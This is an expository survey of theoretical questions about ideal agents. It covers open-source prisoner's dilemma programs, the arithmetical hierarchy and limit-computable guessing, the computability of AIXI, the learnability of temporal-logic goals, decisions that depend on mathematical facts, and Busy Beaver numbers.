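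The budget affects even very simple games. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD against a program that always defects. With a budget of 10 characters, CUPOD cannot find a proof that its opponent defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

The outcome of FairBot against CUPOD was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their system. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects. In this system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so with equal budgets the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect, contradicting FairBot's proof that it cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 4, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

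Other games depend on unsolved problems about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove, within k characters, that its opponent is CUPOD. Against FairBot, the program finds no such proof, so it cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k characters, that the other program's search fails. If FairBot could do this, the proof system would be able to prove in roughly k characters that no proof of roughly that length leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. An agent that used credences instead of proofs might cooperate anyway.

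Even specialists make mistakes about such programs. Critch and colleagues described one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, with a large enough proof-search budget, it defects against every opponent. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect, so "if I cooperate" would be false and the whole sentence would be true. The sentence therefore follows from its own provability, so it is provable by the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

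### Simulation instead of proof

A player could also run the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld's solution, published in a 2019 journal article, is a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies of this program play each other, each run in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, the chain contains 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate.

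The random cooperation gives a defector a small advantage. A player who always defects against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. That does not exceed the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3.

Oesterheld also proved that the simulating program and the original FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the simulating program then cooperates too, either by chance or by copying FairBot. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the simulating program cooperates.

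Simulation has a practical advantage over proof search. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a player can still run the network. However, a program will never halt if it simulates an opponent that never halts, whereas a bounded proof search always halts.

Simulation also becomes harder with more than two players. In a three-player game, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. This is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. These programs can sustain nearly all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues also proved that programs based on simulation cannot achieve all of these payoffs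 without shared random numbers.

### Access to source code

All these results assume that each program can read the other's true source code. Duclaux and colleagues tested what happens when programs have only partial information about their opponents. They gave each of eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD, probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if its opponent was sufficiently likely to be one it would cooperate with. They measured information on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity).

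When programs required a probability of at least 0.8, every equilibrium at an information level of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only with complete information. These figures apply to one small set of programs and one way of generating the probabilities. They also depend on the assumption that FairBot does not find the proofs whose length is an open question. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurred at high levels of information, but there was no single threshold.

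Duclaux and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, as would be the case if players could show each other one program and run another. Then, if players do not choose their programs at random, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

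## Which goals can be met or checked in the limit, 1943 onwards

Someone watching a program can see it halt, but can never see that it will run forever. For many goals, finite observations can likewise confirm only success or only failure, and for others they can confirm neither. Stephen Kleene in 1943 and Andrzej Mostowski in 1946 independently devised a ranking that captures these differences, now called the arithmetical hierarchy.

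### Four goals for a lamp

Suppose a lamp lasts forever and is either lit or dark each day. A goal predicate for the lamp is a condition on its whole history, and the hierarchy ranks such conditions by the quantifiers needed to state them.

| Goal | Written with quantifiers | Level | What a finite observation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit on at least one day | There is a day t on which the lamp is lit | Σ1 | Confirm |
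| Never lit | For all days t, the lamp is dark on t | Π1 | Refute |
| Lit on infinitely many days | For all days s, there is a later day t on which the lamp is lit | Π2 | Neither |
| Always lit from some day on | There is a day s such that for all later days t, the lamp is lit on t | Σ2 | Neither |

Σ means the condition begins with "there is", and Π means it begins with "for all". The number is how many alternating blocks of quantifiers the condition starts with, and a program must be able to check whatever follows them.

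A thousand dark days do not refute the first goal, because the lamp may still be lit tomorrow. No finite record can confirm or refute the third and fourth goals, because the lamp could then be lit every day, which meets both, or dark every day, which meets neither. A goal with a deadline, such as "lit at least once in the first 100 days", is easier to check than all four, because an observer can always tell by day 100 whether it was met.

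Sentences of arithmetic have levels too. Goldbach's conjecture is Π1, and the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 is Π2 as stated. The continuum hypothesis has no such level because it is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, not only whole numbers.

### Histories and programs

"Lit on infinitely many days" can describe a lamp's history or the program that controls the lamp. Someone who only watches the lamp can never confirm that it will be lit infinitely often, because their record grows by just one day at a time. The program is a finite text that already fixes what happens on every day, so if the text is "light the lamp every day", a reader can prove in one line that the lamp will be lit infinitely often.

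For programs in general, the level measures how far a family of questions is from being decidable. "Does program p ever light the lamp?" is the halting problem in another form. "Does p light the lamp on infinitely many days?" is harder, because even a machine with a table of correct answers to every halting question could not decide it for all programs.

### Meeting a goal that nobody can check

The level of a goal limits how well anyone can check it from the history, but not whether an agent can achieve it. An agent that lights the lamp every day meets the goal "lit on infinitely many days", though no observer can ever confirm that it has. The goal "lit on at least one day" is easy to confirm, but an agent with a broken bulb cannot achieve it.

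A goal that cannot be checked is still awkward for whoever sets it. An agent told to light a lamp on infinitely many days has not failed even if it has left the lamp dark for a million days. With the Σ1 goal of lighting the lamp at least once, an agent can still keep putting it off and never do it, though no single delay makes success impossible. A designer can avoid both problems by requiring the lamp to be lit every day. This is stricter than necessary, but it guarantees the original goal, and because it is Π1, any failure shows on the day it happens.

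An agent can also meet some fact-dependent goals without learning the fact. Suppose the lamp must be lit on infinitely many days if program p halts, and on only finitely many if p runs forever. The agent can run p, keep the lamp dark while p is running, and light it every day once p has halted. This works for every p. If the agent had to set the lamp permanently on the first day, no algorithm could choose correctly for every p, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

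### Answers that may change

The lamp in this example displays a guess about p that the agent can correct. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam published the first general studies of such guessing in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in March 1965. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) relaxed the usual idea of a decision procedure in two ways. The procedure may change its answer any finite number of times, and it need not be possible to tell when the answer is final. A computable function f(x, n) gives the guess about question x at stage n, and for each x the guess must eventually settle on the correct answer. Families of questions with such a function are called limit-computable.

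The halting problem is limit-computable. At stage n, after running program p for n steps, the agent guesses "halts" if p has halted and "never halts" otherwise.

If p halts at step 1,000, the agent's guesses are wrong until then and right afterwards, and the agent then knows they are right because nothing can undo the halt. If p runs forever, the agent is right from the start but never knows it, because at every stage it has the same evidence as it would if p were about to halt. No program can avoid this problem for every p. If one could always eventually announce that its guess about p was final, we could decide the halting problem by waiting for the announcement and reading off the guess.

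The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes the same situation for an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold method guesses "yes" until a raven of another color turns up, so it always ends with the right answer about the ravens it observes. A skeptical method gives no answer until the evidence settles the question. The entry quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth.

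Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma, from 1959, identifies exactly which families are limit-computable. They are the ones that a program could decide if it had a table of answers to all halting questions. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose some program decides the family with the help of the table. At stage n, we run it for n steps with a makeshift table, which lists a program as halting only if it halts within n steps. The original program consults finitely many entries. From some stage on all of those are correct in the makeshift table, so the answer is correct too.
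2. Suppose the family is limit-computable. For each stage n, we can write a program that searches for a later change in the guess and halts if it finds one. With the true table, we look up whether this program halts. At the first stage where it does not, the guess is final.

Putnam proved the equivalent result that the limit-computable predicates are those that are both Σ2 and Π2, the class Δ2. He also showed that one fixed maximum on the number of times the agent changes its answer can cover every question exactly when the predicate combines finitely many Σ1 predicates using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "exactly one of programs p and q halts" needs at most two changes. The agent starts with "no", switches to "yes" when one program halts, and switches back to "no" if the other also halts. Knowing the maximum helps only if the agent uses all its changes, since its current answer must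 then be final.

Whether a program lights a lamp infinitely often is not limit-computable. For any guessing method, we can write a program that runs the method on the program's own text. The program lights the lamp on days when the current guess is "finitely many days" and leaves it dark when the guess is "infinitely many days". The method therefore either settles on an answer that the lamp's later behavior makes wrong, or keeps changing its guess forever.

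### Where AIXI falls in the hierarchy

These levels also apply to theoretical models of an ideal agent. Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far. A program's weight halves for each extra bit of length. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies a similar weighting to every environment the agent might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

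Neither is computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how far from computable they are. The total weight of the programs that produce a given sequence is Σ1, in the sense that a computer can keep raising a lower bound on the total by finding more of these programs. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals. The ratio of the computer's estimates converges to the prediction, so predictions are limit-computable, but this ratio can rise or fall along the way, so it gives no reliable bound on either side.

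Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI itself is not computable resembles the proof for the halting problem. If AIXI were a program, some environment could contain a copy of it. The environment could give no reward as long as the agent did what the copy did, and full reward forever once the agent did something else. AIXI's expected reward from its own behavior would then fall to almost zero. But AIXI always gives this environment some fixed weight, so doing something else would eventually have a higher expected reward. AIXI would therefore not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

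In its original form with an infinite future, AIXI is not even limit-computable, at least for some choices of the programming language that determines the weights. There are two reasons for this:

- **Ties.** If two actions have exactly the same value, better and better estimates may never reveal it, and the agent may switch between them forever. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best.
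- **Environments that end.** The original definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever, and whether a history goes on forever is itself hard to compute. The definition also has odd results. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the environment ends, while another pays 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. An agent that knows this and follows the original definition takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent takes the 1.

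With both changes, AIXI is limit-computable, so it has an "anytime algorithm", which someone can stop at any moment to get a provisional recommendation. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should meet this standard, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy, and an ideal that nobody can approximate cannot guide practical research. But an agent in the world has to act on its current recommendation, which may not be the final one.

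More recent work concerns agents that must predict other agents like themselves. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether the probability of a program giving a certain output is above a given threshold, even when the program can consult the same oracle. It avoids the usual self-reference contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a version of AIXI that uses one has a randomized anytime algorithm, which is better than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction from programs with two possible outputs to programs with more. It builds a sequence of partial oracles, tests each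 one in finite time against the first k questions on a list, and shows that the sequence converges to a complete oracle.

### Learning to meet a goal in an unknown environment

An agent may know its goal exactly but not know which actions achieve it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns this by trying actions and observing the results. Researchers often state its goal in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on infinite histories. With F for "eventually" and G for "always", the four lamp goals are F lit, G not-lit, G F lit and F G lit.

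Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which of these goals an agent can learn with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee after a finite number of trials. For any chosen ε and δ, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a strategy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown probabilities. They proved that this is possible if and only if whether the goal has been met is always known within some fixed number of steps. "Lit at least once in the first 100 days" meets this condition, but none of the four lamp goals does.

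Their main example is equivalent to a lamp with two buttons. Each press of the good button has probability p of lighting the lamp permanently, and each press of the bad button has probability p of breaking it permanently. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that knows which button is good can simply keep pressing it, and will light the lamp with probability 1. An agent that does not know can practice on the lamp and reset it, but until some press has an effect, the buttons look the same and it can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

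N = log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

practice presses. For 90% confidence, that is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of presses is enough for every lamp.

The goal here is only Σ1, and anyone can confirm success by looking at the lamp. Being learnable is therefore a stricter requirement than being easy to confirm, and stricter still than being achievable. Yang and colleagues ran several existing learning algorithms on this example. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply, as the theorem predicts.

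The impossibility depends on the agent knowing nothing about p. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) assume that the agent knows the smallest transition probability in its environment. This lets them bound how far their algorithm is from the best strategy after any finite number of learning episodes. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for goals that require something to happen infinitely often, provided the learner can sample any action in any state. It leaves the full range of temporal goals for future work.

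Another option is to change the goal so that a lit lamp counts for less the later it is lit. A long enough first part of the history then determines the score to within any chosen tolerance. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) covers goals of this kind. But it describes several popular methods as optimizing proxies that match the true temporal goal only in a limit the learner never reaches.

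In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) keep the original goal but don't bound how long it takes to learn an optimal strategy. Their algorithm, for goals of the form "eventually reach a target state", works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and gathers enough data that, if this is true, its strategy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If the smallest probability is one in a thousand, for example, the assumption is true from stage 10 onward. The chances of failure from then on have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Because there are only finitely many simple strategies, 1/2ᵏ eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best and the next best, and from then on every stage that succeeds gives an optimal strategy.

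With probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal strategies. The stage at which this begins depends on facts about the environment that the agent does not know, and it appears only in the proof. In benchmark tests, the algorithm found optimal strategies quickly, but the agent has no general way to tell that it has found one.

### Is success in the limit worth anything?

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) argue in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that a guarantee of this kind is useless in practice. They discuss probabilities for sentences of arithmetic that a program can compute only in the limit. They conclude that "for finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile", because no one knows at any finite stage how close the current value is to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low.

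Mercier and colleagues do not object to long-run guarantees in general. They think John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, often quoted against such guarantees, is too quick, because scientists regularly rely on statistical methods that are exactly right only for infinitely large samples. But those methods usually have a known rate of convergence, which scientists can use to work out how large a sample they need. The halting problem cannot have a computable rate, because we could use it to work out when the guess about p was final.

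Convergence also doesn't restrict what a method does by any given stage. A method that converges to the right answers would still do so if we changed it to answer "yes" to everything for the first billion stages.

The usual reply is that convergence is a minimum requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the bold ornithologist on the grounds that, if all ravens are black, the skeptic will never answer the question. This is a good reason to reject methods that do not converge, but it does not help us choose among the many that do.

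Extra knowledge can turn success in the limit into success by a known time. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a learner that knows a hidden rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the sum is odd. A teacher gives the correct answers for 3, 5 and 6, which are even, odd and odd. Two rules still fit, one that adds the last two digits and one that looks only at the third from the right. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, the three answers determine the rule, and the learner knows that it needs no more. However, Lu proves that no program can produce a sufficient list of questions from every possible description of the candidate rules.

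Without such knowledge, a natural policy is to stop once the answers stop changing. Lu tested this on larger rules of the same kind. In one setting, a tenth of the inputs came from the full range and the rest from a narrower one. Learners that stopped this way exceeded the 2% error target in 193 of 600 trials.

How much the objection matters depends on the goal. The agent that lights its lamp infinitely often if and only if p halts needs only a guess that is eventually right. Someone who has to bet today on whether p will halt needs a degree of confidence to know what odds to accept. The guessing method doesn't provide one. It answers "never halts" for every program that is still running, whether that is Antihydra or a program that will finish in a minute.

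## What a goal about a fixed mathematical fact can mean, 1954 onwards

A bet on whether a program halts has a clear meaning, because the bettor can accept or refuse it. The meaning is less clear if an agent's goal is for the program to halt, since nothing the agent does will change whether it halts.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) sets out the standard framework for decisions under uncertainty. A state is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. The agent's goal ranks the consequences, and the agent's credences in the states then determine which act is best.

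Suppose an agent's only goal is that the 10^100th digit of π be even. Since the digit is the same in every state, either every act succeeds or every act fails. If the agent is uncertain about the digit, every act still has the same chance of success. The goal therefore never favors one act over another.

Savage knew that mathematics fits this framework badly. In the book, Savage lists the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, but calls the example "a little anomalous" because the person could work out any digit by thinking hard enough. A footnote accepts that the theory's idealized person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical claim that has a proof or a refutation. Savage also doubted that George Pólya's attempt to give probabilities to conjectures could lead to a formal theory, though Bruno de Finetti was more optimistic.

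### Knowing the answer or having a proof

A designer who gives an agent a goal about a digit probably wants something the agent can affect. For example, the designer may want the agent to find out whether the digit is even. The agent can change what it knows by calculating or by asking a reliable source, and it succeeds if it learns the answer, whether that is even or odd. The goal of knowing that the digit is even is different, because the agent can't achieve it if the digit is odd.

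In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal proposes a definition of knowledge that excludes lucky guesses and answers that the agent would need years to produce. Under this definition, an agent knows that a mathematical sentence is true if it has that information and also has an algorithm that reliably outputs "true" when someone asks, within some limit on time and other resources. Looking up a reliable memory counts as such an algorithm, so someone who has memorized that 197 × 49 = 9,653 knows it, as does someone who can work it out. A designer who wants the agent to be able to do the calculation has to specify that separately.

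The designer may instead want a proof, such as one that Antihydra runs forever. The agent cannot change whether such a proof exists mathematically, which is as fixed as whether Antihydra halts, but it can change whether anyone has written one down. It succeeds if some file contains a proof that a proof checker accepts, using axioms the designer has chosen. Provided the axioms are consistent and include PA, the agent cannot succeed if Antihydra halts or if the axioms do not settle the question. The agent may still have good reason to try if it thinks a proof is likely enough to exist.

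An agent can know a theorem without having a proof of it, and can produce a proof without anyone learning the theorem from it. For example, an expert might tell the agent that the theorem is true, or the agent might print a proof that nobody ever reads.

### A choice between two levers

The designer may also want the agent to choose the action that is best given the fact. Suppose lever A yields 10 if the 10^100th digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd, while lever B yields 4 either way. The agent can pull only one. The right choice is A if the digit is even and B if it is odd.

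If p is the agent's credence that the digit is even, the expected utilities are

EU(A) = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p, and EU(B) = 4.

Lever A is therefore better if p is above 0.4. Five of the ten digits are even, so an agent with no reason to favor any digit has a credence of 0.5. It values lever A at 5 and should pull it. If a fairly reliable source then reported that the digit is odd, and the agent's credence fell to 0.3, lever A would be worth 3 and the agent should pull lever B.

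The agent's choice affects its payoff but not the digit. Pulling A instead of B gains 6 if the digit is even and loses 4 if it is odd. Similarly, the egg was already fresh or rotten before the cook decided whether to use it.

As with the bet on a digit of π, the standard theory does not permit this calculation. Savage treats acts with the same consequences in every state as a single act, so if the digit is even, pulling lever A is the same act as accepting a guaranteed 10. Lipman (1999) gives a similar example in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*. A person chooses between $100 and a box that contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, anyone who has read this rule could in principle deduce that the box contains $200, so the standard theory predicts that a rational person will take the box. But a real person is unlikely to know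 the digit, and a cautious one might take the $100.

### When the agent's own choice is part of the calculation

Some mathematical facts depend on what the agent chooses. Suppose a program runs a copy of the agent on a certain input and outputs twice the result. The program's output is a mathematical fact, which anyone with enough time could work out from its code. But the program outputs 6 if the agent outputs 3 on that input, and 8 if the agent outputs 4. An agent that wants the program to output 8 therefore has a reason to output 4.

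Wei Dai proposed a decision theory for goals of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent has its own source code and a string of data representing all its memories and observations, and it must choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. The designer lists some programs and, for each one, the histories it might produce as far as the agent or the designer knows. This qualification is necessary because a program with fixed text and fixed input will really produce only one history. A utility function then ranks combinations of the listed histories.

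On this reading, the agent can change its own output and everything that follows from it, and it succeeds to the extent that the listed programs' histories rank highly. Dai also covers goals about ordinary events by treating the physical world as a program that runs the agent as a subroutine. The agent cannot influence the digits of π, because calculating them does not involve running the agent. The agent also has to consider what would follow from outputs it will not give, which raises its own difficulties.

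### Ignorance about what sentences mean

The two-lever calculation uses a credence of 0.5 in a claim that is either true in every possible state or false in every one. Philosophers have tried to explain how such a credence can make sense. They usually speak of "possible worlds", complete ways things could have been, which play much the same role as Savage's states.

Robert Stalnaker argued in 1976 and 1984 that ignorance of mathematics is ignorance about language. He took the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds. On this account, all mathematical truths have the same content, the set of all possible worlds, and everyone already believes it. People who seem not to know that 5,801 is prime actually don't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses this necessary truth. The sentence could have meant something else, so it is true in some possible worlds and false in others,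 and a credence of 0.5 in its truth poses no problem.

This account applies to the levers. Lever A pays 10 in some possible worlds and 0 in others, since someone could have built the machine either way. The agent has read a description of the machine but cannot tell which of these worlds the description fits, so its uncertainty is about an ordinary fact, the payoff of a lever. The account is less helpful when the agent only wants the digit to be even. If its goal is for the sentence "the digit is even" to be true, and the digit is odd, the agent could succeed by persuading everyone to use "even" to mean odd.

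Critics object that Stalnaker's account still implies that people know more than they do. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, uses the example of Fermat's last theorem. An ordinary speaker may believe that the sentence stating the theorem has a certain meaning. Because the theorem is true in every possible world, the sentence is true in every world where it has that meaning. If the contents of beliefs are sets of worlds, anyone who believes something also believes whatever follows from it, so the speaker must already believe that the sentence is true.

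Soysal thinks Stalnaker can answer this version by denying that the speaker has the belief about meaning. She thinks a harder case is someone who knows that each of a set of axioms is true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. This knowledge implies that every theorem is true, so on Stalnaker's account the person knows every theorem.

Stalnaker replies that people hold their beliefs in separate fragments, which they have not always put together. Someone stuck on a crossword may fail to think of "dreamt", yet immediately confirm that it is a six-letter English word ending in "mt". Soysal agrees that this happens but doubts that it explains every case. A chess player can have the rules and the position in mind and still miss a checkmate in three moves, because the player has no efficient way to compute it. Soysal's definition of knowledge therefore requires an algorithm as well as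 information. Someone may have an algorithm that lists the axioms but none that finds a proof of a particular theorem.

This explains why the agent does not know the digit. But Soysal's account concerns knowledge and belief, while the choice between the levers depends on the agent's credence. The account does not explain why that credence should be 0.5 rather than 0.3, so it does not settle which lever to pull.

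In *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, Nuffer (2009) raises a different objection, a variant of Alonzo Church's argument about translation. A German reader and an English reader who both learn that 5,801 is prime seem to learn the same thing, but on Stalnaker's account they learn facts about different sentences. The objection matters less for decisions, because both readers would have the same reason to pull a lever that pays out if 5,801 is prime.

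### Impossible worlds

Jaakko Hintikka had analyzed knowledge in terms of possible worlds since 1962. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975), he defended a different way to allow for ignorance of logic, which is to include logically impossible worlds that the agent has not ruled out. In this approach, the agent is ignorant of the digit itself, and not only of facts about sentences. Its position is described by one world in which the digit is even and another in which it is odd. One of them is impossible, but the agent does not know which. If it gives each a credence of 0.5, lever A again has an expected utility of 5.

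The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains that many philosophers who use impossible worlds regard them as abstract objects, such as sets of sentences, rather than as places that exist somewhere. Such a set can contain the sentence "this digit is odd" even if the digit is even.

Impossible worlds also help to make sense of impossible suppositions. To compare the levers, the agent considers what each would yield if the digit were odd. On the usual account, which Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds if Q is true in the most similar possible worlds where P is true. When P is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement counts as true whatever Q is. So if the digit is in fact even, "lever A would yield 0 if the digit were odd" and "lever A would yield 10 if the digit were odd" are both true. With impossible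 worlds, we can look at the most similar worlds in which the digit is odd, and the first statement can be true while the second is false.

Timothy Williamson objects that impossible suppositions have too many consequences. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, 5 + 5 would be 11, and so on, down to 0 being 1. It seems to follow that if someone had given 0 answers to a question, they would have given 1, which is clearly false. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno reply that this follows only if we keep supposing that 0 is 1, in which case the conclusion is acceptable.

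That reply doesn't help much with the levers. If supposing that the digit is odd led the agent to conclude that 0 is 10, it could no longer tell a good payoff from a bad one. The supposition has to leave the arithmetic of the payoffs unchanged, and it is unclear what principle would ensure this. Hartry Field, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarks that set theorists can say a good deal about what would be the case if the axiom of choice were false, because they know what alternative mathematics to consider, but nobody can say anything sensible about how things would be if there were no number 17. Supposing a different digit of π is probably more like supposing there is no 17, since nothing indicates which step of the calculation would have gone differently.

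### Do impossible worlds have enough structure for utilities?

An expected utility calculation requires a definite consequence for each act in each world. In 1982 Veikko Rantala introduced worlds in which each sentence can be true or false regardless of the truth values of the others. In one such world, it may be true that the digit is even, that lever A pays 10 if the digit is even, and that the agent pulls lever A, but false that the agent receives 10. In another, it may be true both that the agent receives 10 and that it receives 0. Neither world has a single payoff to use in the calculation.

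Credences have a similar problem. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.3 to worlds where the digit is only even, 0.3 to worlds where it is only odd, and 0.4 to worlds where it is both. Its credences in "even" and "odd" are then 0.7 each. It would pay up to 7 for a ticket that pays 10 if the digit is even, and the same for one that pays 10 if the digit is odd. If it bought both for 7 each, it would spend 14 and get back only 10, whatever the digit is.

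Worlds without structure may not explain much about knowledge either. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that two of Hintikka's responses to the problem of logical omniscience fail, and that a repaired version of Max Cresswell's approach reduces to a model in which people just know certain sentences. But requiring every world to obey some weaker logic brings back part of the problem, since the agent would know everything that follows by that logic.

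For a single decision, the agent can avoid the difficulty by using a small world fitted to the problem, as Savage recommended. The levers need only two states, "even" and "odd", and a table of each lever's payoff in each state. Nobody has to describe the rest of arithmetic in the "odd" state. The levers are an exception, however, to Savage's view that replacing a small world with a larger one does no harm in principle, because each state of the small world corresponds to a set of states of the larger one. In a world that includes all of arithmetic, one of the two lever states corresponds to no consistent state, so enlarging the world would remove the agent's uncertainty.

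More recent proposals relate the structure of the worlds to the agent's own reasoning. In 2019 Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper proposed a model in which an agent rules out impossible worlds as it reasons. If a conclusion follows in n steps from what the agent knows, the agent can come to know it after n steps of reasoning. In 2021 Richard Pettigrew applied a similar idea to credences. In his version, the agent distributes its credences over "personally possible" worlds, which are those it has not yet ruled out with its limited resources.

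These proposals handle the lever example well. An agent needs only a step or two to rule out a world in which lever A yields both 10 and 0. Ruling out the wrong digit would take about 10^100 steps by known methods, so both "even" and "odd" worlds remain. But which worlds remain does not determine how the agent should divide its credence among them.

Lipman sees other problems with simply adding impossible states to Savage's framework. An agent that can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 would need at least 100,000 states where the standard theory has one, and would have to rank every possible assignment of payoffs to them. Some of the states would be very strange, such as one in which 200 × 1 is not 200. The theory would need that state to describe someone who understands multiplication and has read that a box contains 200 × 1 dollars, but does not realize that this is $200. The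 theory also requires the agent to have sensible preferences after learning any event, even the impossible one in which envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

Lipman solves this by working backwards from the agent's choices, starting with what the agent prefers after receiving each consistent piece of information. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent but the agent reacts to them differently, Lipman adds an impossible state in which one is true and the other is not. The agent never has to rank bets on these states, because they are only part of the description of its preferences. Lipman proves that, under certain conditions, the agent chooses as if it maximized expected utility over the enlarged set of states.

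Lipman acknowledges that one of his conditions excludes an important kind of agent. Suppose an agent has just enough time to deduce Y if it learns X, and just enough to deduce Z if it learns Y. If it learns only X, it may run out of time before it reaches Z. Anyone with a fixed amount of time for reasoning might behave this way, but the condition does not allow it.

The method also describes choices without guiding them. If we see an agent choose lever A over lever B, we can infer that its credence in an even digit is at least 0.4. An agent that is still deciding has no such preference yet, so it has to get its credence some other way.

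## Busy Beaver numbers: from easy to unprovable, 1962 onwards

An agent whose goal depends on a mathematical fact can sometimes learn the fact by calculation, but in other cases it needs a proof or has to act on a credence. All three cases arise from one question that Tibor Radó posed in 1962 about Turing machines of increasing size.

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, when started on a blank tape, which holds only 0s. Machines that never halt are excluded. Radó also scored machines by the number of 1s they leave on the tape, but many later authors count steps.

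The table of an n-state machine has two entries for each state, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. Each entry either halts the machine or gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so there are 4n + 1 options per entry. There are therefore (4n + 1)^(2n) machines with n states, which is 25 for one state and 16,679,880,978,201 for five. Since this number is finite, some halting machine runs at least as long as every other halting machine, so BB(n) exists.

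BB(1) is 1 because a one-state machine that reads a 0 on its first step either halts or moves to another blank square in the same state and repeats this forever. The next three values are 6, 21 and 107. An agent with the goal "state BB(n) correctly" could look these up, but the goal becomes much harder as n grows.

### Why BB outgrows every computable function

Let f be any computable function from whole numbers to whole numbers. We can assume that f never decreases, because otherwise we could replace f(n) with the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(n).

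1. A machine can write n 1s on a blank tape using n states. Each state writes a 1, moves right and passes control to the next.
2. Some fixed machine reads the number n from the tape, calculates f(2n + 1), and then takes more than that many further steps before it halts. Say it has c states, where c does not depend on n.
3. Joining the two gives a machine with n + c states that halts after more than f(2n + 1) steps, so BB(n + c) > f(2n + 1).
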